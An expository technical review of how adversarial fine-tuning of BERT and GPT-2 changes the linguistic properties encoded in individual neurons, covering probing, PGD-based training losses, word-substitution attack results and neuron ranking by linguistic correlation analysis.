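# How adversarial training changes the linguistic properties encoded in the neurons of pretrained transformers

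## Neurons, linguistic properties and the question asked

A pretrained transformer is a neural network that has learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text, and that engineers then adapt to a particular job, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers. These numbers carry grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun, whether it is plural and which verb it goes with, although nobody labelled the training text for grammar. Adversarial training is a variant of the adaptation step in which the network must also give right answers on inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Few researchers have studied whether this variant changes the grammatical information or which of the numbers carry it, and much of their work concerns one model, BERT.

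### From a sentence to vectors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) then trained its encoder, the half that processes the input, as a general-purpose model of English called BERT.

BERT first cuts a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare one may break into several. Each piece gets a starting vector, the sum of one learned vector for the piece itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. In the base version of the model this vector has 768 numbers. It then passes through 12 layers, each of which does two things. Self-attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from all the positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently beside "river"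 and beside "loan". A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. In the original transformer its formula is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The network adds the result of each step to that step's input vector and rescales the sum, so a layer adjusts a vector more than it replaces it. The layer's output again has 768 numbers per word piece.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, define a neuron as one dimension of such a vector. BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons if the starting vectors count as a layer. Dimension 412 of layer 5, for example, is one neuron, and it has a separate value for each word piece in every sentence. When a word has several pieces, Durrani and colleagues use the last piece's vector to represent the word.

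*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of later work, uses "neuron" in a second sense, to mean one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward network, between $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the formula. BERT-base has 3,072 of these in each layer. The value of each one depends on how strongly the incoming vector matches one learned pattern, whereas a dimension of the layer's output combines the input from the layer below with what attention and the feed-forward network added. Results about one kind of neuron therefore need separate evidence before they can be applied to the other.

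Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. The text, about 3.3 billion words, came from books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples for a specific task. This stage updates all the parameters, so it can change how any of the 9,984 neurons behaves.

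### Properties of words and sentences

A linguistic property is a label that linguists attach to a word or sentence. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses a sentence that shows several kinds: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table."

Part-of-speech tags are the simplest kind. In the tag set of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus, "keys" is NNS (plural noun), "cabinet" is NN (singular noun) and "are" is VBP (a present-tense verb in a form other than the third person singular). The set makes finer distinctions than school grammar, with separate tags for past-tense verbs, gerunds and comparative adjectives.

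Agreement is a relation between two words, the subject and its verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linzen and colleagues call such a misleading noun an attractor. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of all cases, but when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. A version that received only the nouns still got about 95% of all cases right. A model can therefore predict the verb's number in most ordinary sentences without identifying the subject, so a high average score on agreement is weak evidence that it has learned syntax.

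Dependency structure resolves the hard cases. It is a tree of labelled links, each running from a word to another word that depends on it. In the example, a link labelled *nsubj* (nominal subject) joins "are" directly to "keys", while "cabinet" is lower in the tree, inside the phrase headed by "keys". Following the *nsubj* link therefore leads to the right noun, however many other nouns intervene.

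### Probes, and information that a model uses

To find out whether a model's vectors contain such a property, researchers train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run words $x$ with known labels $z$ through a trained model $f$ and record the vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. They then train a separate small classifier $g$, the probe, to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$, without changing the model. In most of this work $g$ is linear, which means it multiplies each neuron's value by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $g$ does well on words outside its training data, and clearly better than a suitable baseline, the layer encodes the property.

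A probe's success in predicting a property leaves open whether the model uses that property. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score does not depend on the model's own task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of some property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also cautions that probing, which it describes as the field's primary tool for reading hidden representations, measures whether information is available, not whether it is used causally.

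Testing whether a model uses a linguistic property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's final-layer vectors and measured how its word predictions changed. For each property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from every vector, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

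| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label guess | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

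Part of speech is both encoded and used. Removing it lowers prediction by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for the control. The start of a phrase is easy to read out, but removing it does no harm in these runs, where the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in pretraining, removing phrase starts lowered prediction by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for the random control. They also count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the last row is weak support for that, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage.

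Probes can still help researchers find what a model relies on. Belinkov also reviews work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's internal vectors, which improved its predictions on sentences built to test agreement. Researchers have to check case by case whether a model uses a property it encodes.

### Few neurons or many

A probe on a whole layer gives one score per linguistic property. Neuron-level studies also examine how information about the property is distributed across neurons, usually by ranking the neurons by their weights in a linear probe.

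A property is localised if a few neurons are enough to predict it and distributed if it takes many. Durrani and colleagues found that 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons predicted part-of-speech tags about as well as all of them did (95.86% against 96.04%). A more demanding set of tags, which describes how each word combines with its neighbours into larger phrases, needed 1,500. The number of neurons also varied between part-of-speech tags, from few for interjections to many for plural proper nouns.

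A specialised neuron responds to one property and little else. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call it a focused neuron. Two models can need a similar number of neurons for a task but differ in how specialised those neurons are. XLNet, a pretrained transformer with the same number and size of layers as BERT, also needed about 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, but its neurons tended to respond to single tags, whereas BERT's responded to several.

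How specialised a neuron looks depends partly on how finely the properties are divided. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron in a translation model that takes positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones. This neuron is specialised if tense counts as one property, but shared between two properties if each tense tag counts separately. Many neurons are harder to summarise because they respond to inputs with no evident connection, which is known as polysemanticity.

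*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a neuron stands for a concept. A neuron for "blue" should have a high value on the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its value should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. A ranking taken from a probe does not test the last condition, which is about whether the model uses the neuron.

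Redundancy complicates any comparison between models. Sajjad and colleagues report one analysis in which 85% of the neurons in pretrained models were redundant, meaning that other neurons carried much the same signal. If the top neurons for past-tense verbs differ between two versions of BERT, the information may have changed, or it may only have become easier to read from a different set of redundant neurons.

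### Why adversarial training came into it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited slightly, in a way that should preserve its meaning but changes a model's answer. Suppose a classifier rates "a gripping film with a fine cast" as favourable, but rates it as unfavourable when "gripping" is replaced with "riveting". The version with "riveting" is an adversarial example.

Training on altered inputs of this kind began as a defence against attacks. In language models, much of it changes the vectors instead of the words, shifting each word's starting vector by a small amount chosen to raise the model's error. Few of the shifted vectors correspond to real words. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, note that researchers often use the technique to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to resist attacks.

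Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, measured the effect on film reviews. One version of the technique, PGD-AT, adds the model's error on the nudged vectors to its ordinary error. It raised BERT's accuracy from 93.49% to 93.80% on the IMDB dataset and from 85.27% to 86.59% on the Movie Reviews dataset. The model trained on Movie Reviews also improved on Yelp reviews, which it was not trained on, from 87.06% to 88.16%. Another version, LDS, penalises any change in the model's prediction when the vectors move. It was more accurate than standard BERT on Movie Reviews, slightly less accurate on IMDB, and more than five points less accurate when trained on Movie Reviews and tested on Yelp. Training on sentences with substituted words lowered accuracy on both IMDB and Movie Reviews.

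These gains are small, and Altinisik and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. The gains also don't appear everywhere. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who tuned their adversarial models on grammatical tests rather than for accuracy, got 86.94% on Movie Reviews, compared with 87.05% for ordinary fine-tuning. Still, the improvement was puzzling because adversarial training commonly lowers accuracy on clean inputs in computer vision. Ebrahimi and colleagues cited several earlier language papers in which it had helped, but there was no settled explanation.

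Both groups looked for the reason inside the network. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that BERT loses some of the syntax it acquired in pretraining during ordinary fine-tuning, and that adversarial training slows this loss. Altinisik and colleagues examined individual neurons because they wanted to rule out that their models had simply memorised the training data. They asked whether training against such perturbations changes which linguistic properties the neurons encode, and whether each neuron becomes more specialised in one of them. Finding such changes would not be enough to explain the accuracy, since a sentiment classifier can have a neuron that responds very selectively to past-tense verbs without using it to predict sentiment.

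## Training a standard and an adversarial version of the same model

To compare neurons, researchers need two copies of a pretrained model whose further training differs only in its objective. One copy gets standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on labelled examples. The loss on an example grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The other copy gets adversarial training, which replaces the loss on each example with the loss on a worst-case version of it.

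### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective for image classifiers as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ for the loss, and $\delta$ for a perturbation from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss on the current model. Training then adjusts the parameters to minimise the loss under that perturbation. Because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, the attack has to start again for every update.

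If the loss is small for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, then no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model, but perturbations outside it still might. This limit matters for text, where $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a ball around the word vectors, meaning all shifts whose Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is at most some radius $\epsilon$. A synonym's vector may lie outside the ball, so a model could meet the objective perfectly and still change its answer when somebody replaces "gripping" with "riveting".

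### Projected gradient descent on word vectors

For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the version that Ebrahimi and colleagues use, the attack starts from a small random $\delta$ and then repeats two operations:

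$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad\qquad \delta \leftarrow \frac{\delta}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\epsilon\right)}$$

The operation on the left moves $\delta$ a distance $\eta$, the step size, along the gradient $g$. It divides $g$ by its length so that only the direction of $g$ affects the step. The operation on the right, the projection, shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if $\delta$ is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

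Suppose that a word vector has only two dimensions, the shift $\delta$ starts at zero, the gradient is (3, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the step moves $\delta$ to (0.12, 0.16). This shift has length 0.2, twice the radius, so the projection halves it to (0.06, 0.08). To a first approximation, the loss rises by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A shift of the same length perpendicular to the gradient, (0.08, −0.06), would leave it unchanged. In 768 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so adversarial shifts raise the loss far more than random noise of the same size.

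The next step starts at (0.06, 0.08), where the loss has a different gradient. If that gradient is (4, −3), the step leads to (0.22, −0.04), and the projection brings the perturbation back to about (0.098, −0.018). The perturbation has moved around the edge of the ball towards a point with higher loss. Real recipes use steps smaller than the radius. When the attack ends, the training procedure computes the loss at the shifted vectors, updates the model's parameters and discards $\delta$.

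To test whether PGD comes close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find much worse perturbations. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, though, and an attacker who swaps words isn't confined to the ball that PGD searches.

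### The PGD-AT and LDS losses

Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed inputs alone. The two methods of Altinisik and colleagues keep the ordinary loss as well. With $f(x)$ for the model's prediction and $\ell$ for the loss between a prediction and its target, they minimise

$$\text{PGD-AT:}\quad \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{LDS:}\quad \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \ell\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

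The added terms differ only in their target, which is the true label in PGD-AT and the model's own unshifted prediction in LDS (local distribution smoothness). Suppose the model gives a favourable review a probability of only 0.4 of being favourable, both before and after the shift. The PGD-AT term is large because the model misclassifies the shifted review, while the LDS term is zero because the shift didn't change the prediction. PGD-AT uses gradient ascent to find a shift that increases the loss on the true label, while LDS uses it to increase the disagreement between the shifted and unshifted predictions. LDS therefore can't start from a shift of zero, where the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

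Altinisik and colleagues compare the two methods on the simplest model available, a straight line $y = \theta x$ with one parameter, holding the shift $\delta$ fixed. Ordinary least squares (OLS) plays the part of standard training. For a single data point with $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, their formulas give:

| Method | Loss | Best $\theta$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | $(\theta x-y)^2$ | $\dfrac{xy}{x^2}$ | 0.500 |
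| PGD-AT | $(\theta x-y)^2+(\theta(x+\delta)-y)^2$ | $\dfrac{2xy+y\delta}{x^2+(x+\delta)^2}$ | 1.05 / 2.21 = 0.475 |
| LDS | $(\theta x-y)^2+(\theta(x+\delta)-\theta x)^2$ | $\dfrac{xy}{x^2+\delta^2}$ | 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.495 |

PGD-AT trains the line to pass through 0.5 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$. A line through the origin can't do both, so the fitted slope is flatter. The added LDS term simplifies to $\theta^2\delta^2$, which penalises any nonzero slope and pulls $\theta$ slightly towards zero.

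Altinisik and colleagues argue from these formulas that PGD-AT should stay closer to OLS than LDS does, because $\delta$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and its effects partly cancel. This holds for data spread evenly around zero, but not in general. With the single point above, PGD-AT ends up five times further from 0.5 than LDS does. Adding the mirror-image point $x = -1$, $y = -0.5$ with the same shift makes PGD-AT the closer of the two, at 0.4975 compared with 0.4950 for LDS.

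They also ran a simulation in which the attack determined the shifts. They trained a single neuron 25 times per method on noisy data whose true slope was 0.5. The PGD-AT estimates had a tighter spread than the LDS estimates at both noise levels, but LDS was more accurate at the higher one. They took the tighter spread as a sign of robustness and expected PGD-AT to be more robust than LDS on real text. However, spread across training runs is different from resistance to an attacker, which only an actual attack can test.

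### Changing words or adding data

In word-substitution training, an algorithm looks for a real word that raises the loss when it replaces a word in the example, and the model trains on the altered sentence. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced a fast version called A2T. According to Altinisik and colleagues, A2T uses the gradient at each word's vector to choose which word to replace, then picks a synonym using word vectors built for that purpose.

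Searching for adversarial word replacements is difficult because a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ candidate replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ possible versions, or about 60 million for ten words and five candidates. Greedy methods shorten the search, but training is still slow. Altinisik and colleagues report that on IMDB, standard fine-tuning took 79 minutes, PGD-AT took 158 minutes and A2T took about 1,600 minutes.

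Embedding-space training avoids the search, but it trains the model on inputs that no text could produce. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) says this is why it is hard to explain what the perturbations do to a model, and describes an earlier remedy that restricts each shift to a limited set of directions. Researchers also differ over what to shift. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2021) perturbs the model's table of word vectors, so all occurrences of a word piece shift together, and reports better results than from shifting each occurrence separately.

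Data augmentation creates extra examples once, before training starts. Back-translation, for instance, paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. SSMBA, another method that Altinisik and colleagues test, hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. Neither method looks for versions that the model gets wrong, so a model trained on them isn't adversarially trained in the min-max sense. Adversarial data augmentation is an intermediate form that collects successful attacks in advance and adds them to the training set. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires the defender to know which attack to expect.

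### Three training recipes

Most of the evidence on linguistic properties comes from embedding-space training, but the three main studies applied it differently. Altinisik and colleagues and Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on its original task, predicting each next word from the words before it, instead of adapting it to a classification task.

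| | Altinisik and colleagues | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Elimadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | BERT-base, cased | GPT-2 Small |
| Further training | Sentiment classification; part-of-speech tagging for the neuron analysis | Four text-classification datasets, 6,000 updates each | Next-word prediction, 1 billion tokens |
| PGD steps | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Limit on the shift (L2) | 0.003 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 5 to 10% of the mean embedding norm |
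| Loss | Clean plus adversarial (PGD-AT), or clean plus smoothness (LDS) | Adversarial only | Weighted mix, 20 or 50% adversarial |

The models may also differ in size. Altinisik and colleagues write in their limitations section that all their experiments used BERT-small, but their tables label the standard model BERT with a subscript B, which is common shorthand for BERT-base. The checkpoint usually called BERT-small has 4 layers of 512 dimensions, so it would have about a quarter as many neurons as BERT-base. They may have meant BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, but this isn't clear from the paper.

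The limits on the shift are hard to compare because they are defined differently. Ebrahimi and colleagues limit the shift of a whole text, so a total length of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 word pieces leaves only 0.01 for each. Elimadi limits each token separately, and ties the limit to the average length of the embeddings in the current batch. This prevents the model from making the perturbations insignificant by learning very long word vectors, as it could under a fixed limit. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) describes this problem in early work on LSTMs and solves it by normalising the vectors.

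Even with that caution, 0.003 is very small, about 33 times smaller than the lowest radius Ebrahimi and colleagues tried. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with 3 attack steps and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6. FreeLB is a widely used method that accumulates parameter gradients over the attack steps.

A difference in strength of this size can change the outcome. Li and colleagues varied only the radius in PGD training on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and attacked the resulting models with TextFooler, an algorithm that substitutes similar words. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 77.0% to 54.3%, while accuracy on clean text rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.3%. Raising it to 1 gave no further improvement, because the steps were too short to reach that far. When they removed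 the limit on the radius, clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps and resistance to attack with 10, and both declined beyond that. They suggest that the perturbed examples had by then become too unlike real ones to learn from.

The three studies can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong. A very weak perturbation may leave a model close to what standard fine-tuning would have produced, while a strong one changes it visibly. The loss matters too, because a model can be trained only on perturbed inputs or, as in PGD-AT and Elimadi's 50% mix, on clean and perturbed inputs with equal weight. The results on preserved syntax, part-of-speech neurons and sparse features come from different procedures that are all called adversarial training, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a replication would be.

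### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Altinisik and colleagues measured PGD-AT's gains on IMDB and Movie Reviews (MR) by comparing eight versions of the classifier, which they also attacked with four word-substitution algorithms. The attack success rate is the share of examples on which an attack changes the model's answer, so lower is better. The last two columns show this rate averaged over the four attacks.

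| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB model on Yelp | MR accuracy | MR model on Yelp | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| SSMBA (augmentation) | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation (augmentation) | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| A2T (word substitution) | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
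| A2T-MLM (word substitution) | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| BERT-Attack (word substitution) | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| LDS (embedding space) | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| PGD-AT (embedding space) | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 |

PGD-AT has the best accuracy in every column. On IMDB, however, attacks succeed against it more often than against standard BERT (66.2% versus 63.8%), and the best defence is back-translation, which involves no adversary. PGD-AT is less vulnerable than LDS on average on both datasets, as Altinisik and colleagues expected from the regression experiment, but on IMDB both models are more vulnerable than standard BERT.

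The averages hide a large split between the attacks:

| Attack | BERT, IMDB | PGD-AT, IMDB | BERT, MR | PGD-AT, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 43.0 | 33.8 | 20.9 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

On Movie Reviews, PGD-AT's small average advantage over standard BERT comes entirely from one attack, A2T. Against the other three, it does slightly or clearly worse. A2T is the only one of the four that chooses its targets by the gradient at the word vectors, which PGD-AT trains against. TextFooler deletes words to see which matter most, BAE masks part of the text and uses a language model to propose replacements, and PSO searches more broadly over combinations of substitutions. PGD-AT may therefore protect the model against attacks that follow the same gradient and do little against others. Altinisik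 and colleagues make the related argument that word-substitution training resists attacks better because only its perturbations can match the attacker's.

Other researchers got different results for both accuracy and robustness. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports that A2T can raise accuracy on the training domain, on other domains or on both, whereas in the table above A2T lowers it everywhere. Li and colleagues found that PGD training on IMDB reduced TextFooler's success rate from 88.8% to 72.3% and raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 93.2%. Altinisik and colleagues, by contrast, saw TextFooler's success rate rise by 14 points on the same dataset.

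The two studies gave their attackers different amounts of freedom. Li and colleagues let them change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, capped the number of synonyms, and required a minimum similarity to the original. The strength of training is another possible explanation, given the effect of the radius on AG News, but no experiment separates the two. In the comparison of neurons, "adversarially trained" describes only how a model learned. Whether the model is also more robust than the standard version depends on the training recipe and the attack, and has to be measured.

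### What to match before comparing neurons

The neurons of two models could differ for many reasons besides the perturbations, the most basic being that the models started from different checkpoints. Two networks pretrained from different random starting values can store the same information in different places, in which case dimension 412 of one has no particular relation to dimension 412 of the other. All three studies avoided this problem by starting each pair of models from the same pretrained checkpoint.

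Both versions should also train on the same data for the same number of updates, because a model that trains for longer has more opportunity to drift from its checkpoint. Elimadi matched these most closely, training every version of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens in the same order for 1,908 updates. Computation can't be equalised at the same time, since a ten-step attack needs ten additional gradient calculations per batch. A third model trained on random shifts of the same length as the adversarial ones would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of choosing the worst direction.

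The models should also be about equally good at their task. Otherwise a difference in their neurons may only show that one of them learned the task less well. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' study, the standard and adversarial accuracies are within 0.7 points of each other on all four datasets. Elimadi set a minimum score on a test in which the model must complete sentences like "After Anna and Ben met, Ben gave a book to" with the right name. All the trained models scored between 99.4% and 99.6%. But on a second test, in which the model must give a year later than a given one, the selected adversarial model scored 0.442 and the standard one 0.671. The models therefore have to match on the ability under study.

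Elimadi also checked that the adversarial training had worked. An early version, trained from scratch against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack, so it had learned to resist only the attack used in training. Elimadi therefore required the final models to have nearly the same loss under both attacks, and four of the six adversarial candidates did. Under attack, the selected model's loss rose by 0.362 and the standard model's by 1.642. Altinisik and colleagues report attack results only for their sentiment classifiers, not for the separate part-of-speech taggers whose neurons they analysed.

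Choosing the settings can also bias a comparison. Ebrahimi and colleagues tuned their models on a grammatical test, trying four radii, and also reported results on that test. In effect, they had four attempts at a good score with the adversarial model and only one with the standard model. Their other tests are less affected, though they use the same selected models.

Training also needs to be repeated with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of the output layer, so two standard models with different seeds will already differ somewhat in their neurons. Any effect of adversarial training has to be compared with this variation, which none of the three studies measured. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned each model once and averaged its ten best checkpoints, all from the same run. Elimadi trained every model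 with the same seed and lists the missing variation among the limitations. Altinisik and colleagues report only single figures for both neurons and accuracy. When a neuron ranking differs between their standard and adversarial models, we don't yet know how much it would have differed between two standard ones.

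## Ranking neurons by linguistic correlation analysis with NeuroX

Researchers rank the neurons in each version of a model, standard and adversarial, by how strongly they indicate a linguistic property. One way to do this is linguistic correlation analysis (LCA), which trains a linear probe on all the neurons together and measures each neuron's importance by the size of its weight in the probe. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced LCA for LSTM networks, and Durrani and colleagues later applied it to BERT.

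### From tagged text to a trained probe

LCA starts with text in which every word has a label. Dalvi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 sentences from their models' training data and tested it on 4,000 others. They labeled parts of speech with automatic taggers, using a different one for each language. This makes large samples easy to label, but if a tagger regularly mistakes gerunds for nouns, for example, the probe learns the mistake as part of the property.

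Running the tagged sentences through the model gives a table of neuron values, with one row per word and one column per neuron. For BERT-base, the table has 9,984 columns if it covers all the layers, though researchers can also analyse one layer at a time.

When BERT splits a word into pieces, the vectors of the pieces have to be reduced to one vector for the word. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, give the example of "Mauritians", which BERT splits into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s". Durrani and colleagues' rule of keeping the last piece would represent this word by its plural ending. The alternatives are to keep the first piece or average all four, but a comparison of two models needs to use the same rule for both. The choice probably matters most in the lowest layer, because the starting vector for "s", before any attention, contains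 no information about the rest of the word.

The probe is a logistic regression, which gives word $i$ the tag $l$ with probability

$$P_\theta(l\mid x_i)=\frac{\exp(\theta_l\cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\theta_{l'}\cdot z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the word's row of neuron values and $\theta_l$ is a list of weights for tag $l$, one per neuron. Their dot product is the linear probe's weighted sum, which is the tag's score. The formula converts the scores of all the tags into probabilities that add up to 1. With 45 tags, a probe on all 9,984 neurons of BERT-base has 9,984 × 45 = 449,280 weights.

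Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i\log P_\theta(l_i\mid x_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The other two penalise the weights, a combination known as elastic-net regularisation. Dalvi and colleagues preferred a linear probe because its weights directly show how much each neuron contributes. They also cite earlier work in which more flexible probes showed similar trends.

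### What the two penalties do

The L1 penalty, $\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, adds up the absolute values of the weights. Shrinking a weight lowers this penalty at the same rate however small the weight already is, so a weight shrinks to about zero unless it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. This leaves a few neurons with large weights. The L2 penalty, $\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, adds up the squares, so it penalizes large weights heavily and small ones very little.

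The L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they treat neurons that carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 sum is 1 whether the weight is all on one neuron or split evenly, but the L2 sum falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when the weight is split. With the L1 penalty alone, either neuron could end up with all the weight by chance, and the other would look irrelevant. Adding the L2 penalty gives the even split the lowest total penalty. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected single neurons to carry some properties and groups of neurons to carry others.

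Sharing weight between two neurons can lower their ranks. A third neuron with a weight of 0.6 would now rank above both members of the pair, at 0.5 each, even though the pair together contributes more. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a neuron lacks the information, especially in pretrained models, where many neurons are redundant.

To set the strengths, Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each penalty, in every combination, on English part-of-speech tagging. These are the probe's accuracies with only one penalty switched on:

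| Strength | L1 only | L2 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 |
| 0.00001 | 93.41 | 94.01 |
| 0.0001 | 90.87 | 93.99 |
| 0.001 | 82.80 | 93.71 |
| 0.01 | 47.73 | 91.28 |
| 0.1 | 14.30 | 80.51 |
| 1 | 14.30 | 14.30 |

When accuracy is 14.30%, the penalty has presumably pushed every weight to about zero, so that the probe gives all words the same tag. Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 1e-5 for every language, model and property in the study. This gave an accuracy of 93.40%, compared with 94.01% without penalties. The loss of 0.61 points comes almost entirely from the L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of 1e-5 has no visible effect on accuracy, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether it was strong enough to share weight among correlated neurons as intended.

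### From weights to a ranking

For a single tag, LCA sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. Take an invented probe with three neurons and two tags:

| Tag | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Verb | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The order for nouns is neurons 1, 2, 3, and the order for verbs is 2, 3, 1. Neuron 2 comes second for nouns because of a negative weight. A high value lowers the noun score and raises the verb score, so the neuron helps the probe recognise nouns by having low or negative values on them. The words on which its value is highest will mostly be verbs, so a neuron that is salient for a tag need not be active on words with that tag.

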